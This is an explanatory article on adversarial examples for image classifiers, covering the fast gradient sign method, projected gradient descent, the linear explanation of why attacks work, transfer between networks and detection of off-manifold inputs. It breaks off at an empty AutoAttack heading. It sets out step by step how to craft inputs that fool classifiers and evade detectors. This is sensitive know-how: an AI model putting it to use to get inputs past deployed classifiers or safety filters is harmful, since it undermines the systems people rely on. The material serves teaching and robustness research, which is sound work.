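# Adversarial examples and their detection: the fast gradient sign method and inputs off the data manifold

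## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to be off the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by moving each colour value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, 0.007 is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot see the difference.

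Researchers have since tried to explain why such a small change works, and to find out whether a test could tell the altered picture from a real photograph. One common idea is that the altered picture no longer lies on the "data manifold", the thin region of pixel space that natural pictures occupy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the explanations for why the attacks succeed.

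### Logits, softmax and confidence

An image classifier is a function that takes a long list of pixel values, x, and returns one of k labels. In a neural network the last layer produces one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, z_k into probabilities:

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give the top class 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and they always add up to one across the network's classes. A network with only the classes "panda" and "gibbon" will therefore split all the probability between those two, even when the picture shows a teapot.

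Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the output for input x fits the correct label y. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, which is about 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 4.6 if it is 1%. The training algorithm uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the picture so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to make the panda picture, uses only the sign of each number in the gradient.

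### How small is small?

The perturbation η is the difference between the altered input and the original. Two measures of its size are common in the literature. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, max |η_i|, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ η_i²). The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, uses colour pictures of 32×32 pixels. With three colour channels, each picture has 3,072 features, each between 0 and 1. The usual limit on an attacker's change to a picture in this dataset is an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every feature by that amount gives an L2 norm of 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. But an L2 limit of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to change three features from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,069 untouched, which the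 L∞ limit rules out. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, therefore means little without the norm and the ε.

Both norms are proxies for whether a human would still give the picture the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ norm by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when every feature moves by less than that. For MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey-scale handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily.

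*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the customary budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is so unrealistically strong that even simple detectors catch nearly all the attacks that one standard attack suite produces with it. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to looking for the *smallest* change that flips a label. That is a reasonable way to study how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two classes and will use the whole budget to get a confident wrong answer. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget instead of reporting it at a single point.

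### The discovery

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By Biggio and Roli's account, they had set out to visualise what networks learn, and they expected that turning one label into another would take visible changes to the object or its background. They posed it as a constrained optimisation problem. Given a picture x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, find the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l while every pixel stays in its legal range:

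$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Finding the exact smallest change r that makes a neural network assign label l to an input is too hard. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" approximates it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, using a general-purpose optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS), and searches over the weight for a solution that changes the network's label to l.

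This worked on every network and picture tested. One small MNIST network had a test error of 1.64%, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise nearly twice that size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors on those images. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size, and robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

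Also surprisingly, an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained a network on each, and tested the second network on adversarial examples made for the first. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them, a modest increase over the 2.4% error rate for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size still gave only 2.7%. This suggests that adversarial examples are not accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they form extremely improbable but densely scattered pockets, like the rational numbers among the reals, but said they did not understand how often such pockets occur.

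Evading classifiers was already a subject in computer security. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and co-workers, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. For some years many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov, in which the most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the samples, a result Šrndić and Laskov credited to the nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear models, and gradient-based attacks soon defeated similar detectors. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; open copy 2017) showed that such attacks evade both support vector machines (an older family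 of classifiers) and neural networks. Surviving an attack designed for a different system is weak evidence of security, and this also applies when testing detectors of adversarial examples.

The security literature still calls attacks on a trained model "evasion", as opposed to "poisoning", which corrupts the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of the whole field, which it calls adversarial machine learning.

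### The data manifold

Suppose you photograph a sculpted head in 64×64 greyscale pixels, changing only three things between shots: how far the head turns left or right, how far it tilts up or down, and where the lamp is. Each photograph is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Because these three settings determine the whole image, the photographs all lie on a curved three-dimensional sheet within that space. The sheet is a manifold, which *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines as a smooth object that looks flat close up and that d coordinates are enough to describe locally. The number d, here 3, is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, and the number of features, here 4,096, is the ambient dimension.

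The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data of all kinds lie on or near such a sheet, with d far smaller than the number of features. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call it controversial and repeat two arguments for it from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and co-workers. The first is that every picture has close neighbours, which small changes in contrast or brightness can produce. The second is that pixels drawn at random practically never form a meaningful picture, so real pictures must occupy a tiny part of the space.

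Pope and colleagues also tried to measure d. Their estimator relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a data point: doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d on a d-dimensional sheet. If T_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d = \left[ \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{T_k}{T_j} \right]^{-1}$$

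In high dimensions, a point's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it, so the logarithms shrink towards zero and the estimate grows. In a test on artificial pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs, the estimate settled near ten. On real data, the estimates varied with k, the number of neighbours, from 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures have 150,528 pixel values.

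These estimates depend on the method used. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives 97 dimensions for MNIST, using a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) instead of neighbour distances. That is still far below 784, but it is several times the other estimate. The estimate also depends on the scale of measurement. As the particle physics paper *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) illustrates, a thin noisy thread looks like a one-dimensional line from far away and a three-dimensional tube up close. The data may not even lie on a single manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and co-workers that different classes of image occupy disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric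 Deep Learning* (2025) says that machine-learning researchers often abuse the word "manifold", and notes that nothing guarantees that real data have the smoothness the mathematics requires.

An off-manifold input lies at a measurable distance from the data manifold. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of natural photographs, so researchers have to estimate that distance from samples, and any claim that an input is off the manifold is subject to errors in the estimate. Small random changes easily move an input off the manifold. If MNIST has 13 intrinsic dimensions out of 784, then on average less than 2% of the squared length of such a change lies along the manifold (about 12% if the right figure is 97), and the rest points away from it. Yet random noise of this kind had little effect on the network that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, so leaving the manifold cannot be enough by itself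 to fool a classifier.

### Inputs that do not belong

Adversarial examples differ from other inputs that a classifier was never meant to handle. For a network trained on the ten classes of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, a photograph of a house number is an out-of-distribution input. It comes from a different source than the training data, none of the ten labels is right, and nobody need have intended harm. It may still lie on the manifold of house-number photographs. Television static is meaningless noise. If each feature is uniformly random, the static typically lies at an L2 distance of 16 or more from any given photograph. An adversarial example within the usual limit on perturbation size is at most 1.74 from the original photograph, and the original label is still correct.

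Classifiers can also make confident mistakes on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise with 3,072 features to a CIFAR-10 network. The network assigned some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of the samples, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 84.4%. They concluded that such models "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data".

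### Labels given inputs, and the inputs themselves

Softmax probabilities describe the label given the input, p(y | x), and a classifier that learns only this is called discriminative. A generative model describes how probable an input is, either overall, p(x), or among inputs of class y, p(x | y). Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that a discriminative score contains no evidence about p(x). Training does little to constrain the score in regions without training data.

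Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common, and that an input has probability density 10⁻³⁰⁰ under the model of cats and 10⁻³⁰³ under the model of dogs. By Bayes' rule, p(cat | x) is 99.9%, even though the input is extremely improbable as either animal, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two densities. A generative classifier, which picks the class under which the input is most probable, also answers "cat", but it computes both densities and could reject the input because they are so small.

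A detector is a test that accepts an input or flags it as suspect, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that it scores a random suspect input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If one input in a thousand is adversarial and the false positive rate is 5%, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it could catch. An attacker who knows about the detector can also take it into account when choosing how to change the input, so researchers distinguish an ordinary evaluation from a detector-aware test, in which the attacker does this.

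## Why can changes too small to see add up to a wrong answer?

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the scattered pockets of wrong answers they found came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. Tiny changes to many inputs of a linear function can add up to a large change in its output.

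### Adding up small changes

The simplest classifier for two classes computes a single logit, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$z = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

It picks the first class if z is positive and the second if z is negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into the probability of the first class. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the weighted sum splits into two parts:

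$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

The attacker controls only the second part, which is the sum of the terms w_i η_i. An L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker set each η_i anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others. Each term is therefore largest when η_i has the full size ε and the same sign as w_i, and it then equals ε|w_i|. Doing this for every feature gives η = ε·sign(w), and the logit rises by

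$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \varepsilon m n$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), m is their average absolute value and n is the number of features. No other change within the budget raises the logit more. The attacker uses −ε·sign(w) to lower the logit by the same amount.

Suppose a model has 784 features, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. If an attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the logit, each change lowers it by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 784 together lower it by 3.92. A logit of 2 would fall to −1.92, and the probability of the first class would fall from 0.88 to 0.13. Changing each pixel by just over 0.051 would have been enough to change the answer.

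Suppose each pixel still changes by 0.1, but up or down at random. About half the terms raise the logit and the rest lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of 784 random signs has a standard deviation of √784 = 28, so the typical shift is 28 × 0.005 = 0.14. The logit ends up near 1.86 or 2.14, and the probability stays between about 0.86 and 0.90. The deliberate change is no larger than the random one in either the L∞ or the L2 norm, but it has 28 times the effect. This would explain why the networks that Szegedy and colleagues attacked were so resistant to random noise.

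*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers in general, the random noise needed to change the answer is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor proportional to √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography", steganography being the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A person looking at the digit sees strokes and a background, and barely notices the faint pattern of +0.1 and −0.1. A linear model's logit depends only on how well the input lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that matches the signs of those weights can affect the logit more than the strokes do.

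The same reasoning works for the L2 norm. The shortest route to the boundary between the classes runs along w, and its length is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. In the example that is 2/1.4, or about 1.43. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that crossing the classifier's boundary produces an adversarial example only if the true class stays the same, so the original input has to be further from the true boundary than from the classifier's.

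### Does the number of features matter?

The budget ε does not depend on the picture's size, but the shift εmn grows with the number of features n. With the weights and budget of the example, the shift would be only 0.05 for a model with 10 features, but 15.4 for one with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 picture. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

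Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of dimension on real networks. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels, to change the number of features but not the content. They then trained 192 networks across three datasets and four architectures, with and without defences, and looked for the smallest change that would fool each network on each picture. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per feature needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, where the task was to name the generator.

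So larger pictures were easier to attack, as expected from the linear argument, but the effect was much weaker than the formula alone implies. The largest pictures have 39 times as many features as the smallest, so if the logits and the average weight stayed the same, the necessary ε would fall by a factor of 39 and its square by about 1,500. One possible reason, which Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised as an objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, is that the original score w·x can also grow with n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the architecture of the networks.

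### Threes and sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, the one-logit model described above. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and it got 1.6% of the clean test digits wrong. After they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, it got 99% wrong.

For logistic regression the attack is exact, and each digit's margin determines whether the attack will flip it. If the two classes are labeled y = 1 and y = −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right, and it measures how far the logit is from changing sign. The attack reduces every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so it flips the digits whose margin is smaller than this amount. An error rate of 99% at ε = 0.25 means that nearly every digit had a margin below a quarter of the L1 norm of the weights.

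The result depends on the weights, even in a linear model. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) repeated the test with weights that started as the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. They trained the model with L2 weight decay, a penalty on the L2 norm of the weights. The same attack then caused a 59% error rate instead of 99%, but the model misclassified 4% of clean digits.

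### Training against the worst case

The worst change to a linear model's input has a formula, so researchers can put it directly into the training loss. The ordinary loss of logistic regression on one example is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(t) = log(1 + e^t) is the softplus function. Softplus is close to zero when t is very negative and close to t when t is large and positive, so the loss is almost zero for a confident right answer and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the logit for a confident wrong one.

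The attacker replaces x with x − εy·sign(w). Because y² = 1, the margin becomes

$$y\bigl(w \cdot (x - \varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)) + b\bigr) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

and the average loss on attacked examples is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\zeta\bigl(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\bigr)$$

(The formula in the 2014 paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would reward large weights for one of the two classes. Galloway and colleagues point out that the paper had left the label out of the attack, and they give the corrected version.)

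This looks much like L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a multiple of the L1 norm to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\zeta\bigl(-y(w \cdot x + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Unlike weight decay, the adversarial loss has the L1 term inside the softplus, where a large margin can cancel it. In the 784-feature example, ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92. An input with a margin of 2 has an ordinary loss of 0.13 and an adversarial loss of 2.06, so training still pushes strongly to change the weights. With a margin of 10, the adversarial loss is only 0.002. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 adds 3.92 to the loss in both cases, and it keeps pushing the weights towards zero however well the model separates the classes.

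Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regarded weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training. It overstates the danger even more when there are many classes, because a single perturbation η usually cannot line up with the weights of every class. In their MNIST experiments with a maxout network (a type of deep network described below), adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25. L1 weight decay on the first layer was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that value, and the network's error rate on its training data stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but brought no benefit.

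Galloway and colleagues doubted the comparison, noting that it rested on a single reported figure. In their own logistic regression runs at ε = 0.25, the penalty did not disappear. Early in training, most margins are small and the softplus is nearly linear, so the L1 term acts like weight decay. It shrinks the weights, which also shrinks the margins that were supposed to cancel it. The resulting model classified about 96% of clean digits correctly and 71% of attacked ones. But it did no better than chance when they set a small number of well-chosen pixels to full brightness, an attack under which their undefended model still performed well. The adversarial loss protects only against the kind of change it was derived for.

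### From linear models to deep networks

A deep network is not a linear function, so the argument needs another step. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to how engineers choose the units that make up a network. Training sends gradients backwards through the layers, and a unit whose output has flattened out sends back almost nothing. Engineers therefore prefer units that stay close to linear:

- A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, t). It is a straight line for positive inputs and zero for negative ones.
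- A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions of its inputs.
- A long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, which handles sequences such as text, carries information from one step to the next largely by addition.

Even older networks with S-shaped sigmoid units behave almost linearly, because their designers tune the units to operate mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve.

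A network of ReLU or maxout units is piecewise linear. If a change to the input keeps every unit on the same linear piece, each logit is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and backpropagation can find the weights. An attacker can then treat the network like logistic regression and use the gradient of the loss in place of the weight vector w, as the fast gradient sign method does. A realistic change moves many units to other pieces, so the attack will work only if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues took the attack's high success rate on deep networks as evidence that they do.

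"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots all ten logits of a maxout network against ε, the size of the change, as an image of a handwritten 4 moves in the direction of the attack. The logits follow conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers stay the same over a wide range of ε. One digit is not much evidence, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur only in tiny pockets of the input space.

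Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √n factor also applies to nonlinear classifiers, up to a constant, if the boundaries between classes are flat enough near the input. Their theorem also covers partly random attacks. If the attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions, the smallest change that fools the classifier should be about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. In tests on four image networks, with 1,000 pictures for each, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this prediction, even when m was only a hundredth of n. On ImageNet pictures, the factor for purely random noise is about 400. In one example, noise strong enough to make a network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke was plain to see, while the adversarial change with the same effect was not.

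These results show that the boundaries are fairly flat close to real pictures, but not that this flatness is why the boundaries are so near. Fawzi and colleagues said they were not trying to explain the instability.

If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the properties that make networks easy to train also make them easy to fool. They tried to avoid this by building deep networks from units with quadratic terms, which curve much more, but every version with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data. Unlike a linear function, a network with a large enough hidden layer can stay constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points, although ordinary training does not optimize for this.

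### Why the same picture fools different networks

The linear account also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In a linear model, η only needs to point broadly against the weights and be large enough to cause an error. If errors came from tiny pockets instead, there would be no obvious reason for two networks to have those pockets in the same places.

A second model might also have 784 weights, each 0.05 or −0.05, but with signs that match the first model's on only 80% of the features. An attack on the first model would shift the second model's logit by (0.8 − 0.2) × 3.92 = 2.35, enough to turn a logit of 2 negative. Even with 60% agreement, the shift would be 0.78, more than five times the typical effect of random noise.

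Different networks that misclassify the same picture also tend to give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights should change little from one sample of the data to another, since otherwise it would not generalise to new pictures.

To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave them to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its logits. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to how close an input is to stored centres and loses confidence far from them. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the models make errors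 at different rates, so Goodfellow and colleagues also counted only the cases in which both models of a pair were wrong:

| Models compared | Same wrong label when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Softmax and maxout | 84.6% |
| RBF and maxout | 54.3% |
| RBF and softmax | 53.6% |

Picking one of the nine wrong digits at random would give 11% agreement. The 84.6% figure fits the idea that the deep network behaves much like a linear one. The RBF figures are more ambiguous. Goodfellow and colleagues took them to mean that even the RBF network has a strong linear component, though they acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake. Another possibility is that an altered 4 really does contain some evidence for a 9, which any reasonable classifier would pick up.

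*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) reviews several later explanations that do not depend on linearity. One is that different networks have similar boundaries between classes. Another is that each network has many adversarial directions, and the more it has, the more likely they are to overlap with another network's. The paper also cites work by Papernot and colleagues showing that the problem also affects decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, neither of which is linear.

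*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to the data. Natural pictures contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Networks trained on separate samples from the same source learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an attack on one network's patterns also works against another's. This is compatible with the linear account, which explains transfer by the similar weights that networks learn, but it places the cause in the data rather than in the shape of the function.

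### Noise training and ensembles

Training on noisy pictures does little to protect a network against adversarial examples, which suggests they are not just another kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on MNIST digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with each pixel changed by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25. Under the fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.25, the two networks got 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits wrong, with about 97% confidence in their mistakes. A network trained without noise got 89.4% wrong.

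The 784-feature example shows why training on noisy copies fails to protect a network. Random signs typically shift the logit by about 0.14, while the attack shifts it by 3.92, which is 28 standard deviations from the average random shift. A network could train on noisy copies indefinitely without being exposed to anything like the attack. Many of these copies are even easier to classify than the original because the noise pushes the logit toward the correct class.

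Averaging several networks gave little protection against adversarial examples in one experiment, which suggests that the examples don't come mainly from the quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with different random starting weights and order of training examples, and combined their predictions. With ε = 0.25, an attack on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%. An attack on only one of the twelve networks still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the ensemble.

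If the twelve networks had unrelated weights, an attack on one would have almost no effect on the other eleven, and averaging the logits would reduce its effect to about a twelfth. In the example, the shift of 3.92 would shrink to 0.33. Instead, the ensemble's error rate fell by only about three percentage points, so the networks must have shared most of the weakness. That rules out quirks of initialisation as the main cause. But all twelve had the same architecture and training data, so the test cannot show whether the weakness comes from near-linear units or from the digits themselves.

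## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and how strong is it?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attacks a deep network as if it were a linear model, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights.

### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). For a small enough change η, the loss is approximately linear:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + g \cdot \eta$$

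The attacker wants to make g·η as large as possible. As with the weights of a linear model, the best change under an L∞ budget is η = ε·sign(g), which gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

If the loss really were linear, it would rise by ε‖g‖₁.

An L2 budget limits the length of the whole change, so a large change to one feature leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·η is at most ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂, with equality only when η points the same way as g. The best step is therefore the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

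$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

If the gradient is 1 for one pixel and 0.01 for another, the sign step moves both by ε, while the L2 step moves the first a hundred times as far as the second.

In practice, FGSM has five stages:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Keep the weights fixed and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
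3. Replace each number in the gradient with its sign: 1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range, usually 0 to 1.

Clipping weakens some of the changes. For example, the background pixels of an MNIST digit are already 0, so clipping cancels any decrease there.

The method takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much as one step of ordinary training. The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used needs many passes for each picture. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can compute the loss for that label and subtract the gradient's signs instead of adding them. Both versions require the network's weights, or those of a similar network if the attacker is relying on the example to transfer from one to the other.

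### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one logit:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad z = 2h_1 - h_2$$

A positive logit means class A. The input (0.8, 0.5) belongs to class A, and the network classifies it correctly because both hidden units equal 0.3, which makes the logit 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Both units are active at this input, so near it the network computes z = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, and the gradient of the logit is (1, 3). The loss for class A falls as the logit rises, so the gradient of the loss is −0.43 × (1, 3), where 0.43 is the probability the network gives the other class. Both components are negative, so with ε = 0.2 the attack lowers each coordinate by 0.2 and moves the input to (0.6, 0.3).

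The linear formula predicts a logit of 0.6 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.5 at the new input, but the true logit is −0.3. Partway through the step, x₁ + x₂ dropped below 1 and h₁ switched off, so the rest of the step no longer lowered h₁. The label still flips, and the probability of class A falls from 0.57 to 0.43. FGSM uses the linear approximation only to choose a direction, so it can work even when the approximation gets the size of the effect wrong.

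### Error rates, then and later

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on the standard networks of 2014. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. This ε is not comparable with today's 8/255, because Goodfellow and colleagues had preprocessed the pictures so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

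In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested FGSM on ImageNet with the Inception v3 network. Even the smallest ε they tried roughly halved the network's accuracy. Increasing ε did little more damage until it reached about 32/255, where the noise is conspicuous. By contrast, a linear model's logit would keep falling in proportion to ε.

One step is still often enough to fool a network with no defence. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that FGSM succeeded on 95.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures against a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network. An attack with many steps succeeded on 99.3%, and a suite of four attacks succeeded on all of them. These differences are small, but they grow once a network has had some training against attacks, and FGSM can then be a badly misleading test of robustness.

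### What one step misses

In the small network, FGSM did not find the worst input within its budget:

| Input | (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| L2 step of length 0.2 | (0.737, 0.310) | 0.047 | 0.426 | −0.332 |
| Worst input within the L∞ budget | (0.7, 0.3) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

After h₁ switches off, the logit is x₂ − x₁, so lowering x₁ further raises it. FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the start, so it keeps lowering x₁ after this has stopped helping the attack. The L2 step is shorter and changes neither feature by more than 0.2, yet it lowers the logit more.

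Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the L∞ version as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Bigl(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here α is the step size, 𝓛 is the loss, f_θ is the network, and S(x) is the set of inputs within the budget. The projection Π moves any feature outside S(x) or the valid pixel range back to the nearest allowed value.

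With α = 0.1, PGD's first two steps in the small network follow FGSM's path, through (0.7, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.3). The gradient there is different because h₁ is off. The third step raises x₁ to 0.7 and lowers x₂ to 0.2, and the projection puts x₂ back at 0.3, which gives (0.7, 0.3), the worst input in the table. If the network also added a constant 0.35 to its logit, FGSM would end at a logit of 0.05 and fail, while PGD would reach −0.05 and flip the label.

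In a paper presented in 2018, Madry and co-workers made PGD the standard attack. They started it from a random point within the budget, so an attacker can run it several times and keep the best result. Researchers call PGD with ten steps PGD-10. When Huang and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, they use ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to 20/255, so the attack has room to change direction.

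More steps do not help if the gradient is useless, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose we multiply the small network's output weights by 1,000. Every logit keeps its sign, so the network gives the same answers and the same inputs fool it. But the logit at the original input is now 300, and the network gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. The loss gradient has that probability as a factor, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and PGD both return the original picture unchanged, and the network would appear robust at this input.

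### AutoAttack

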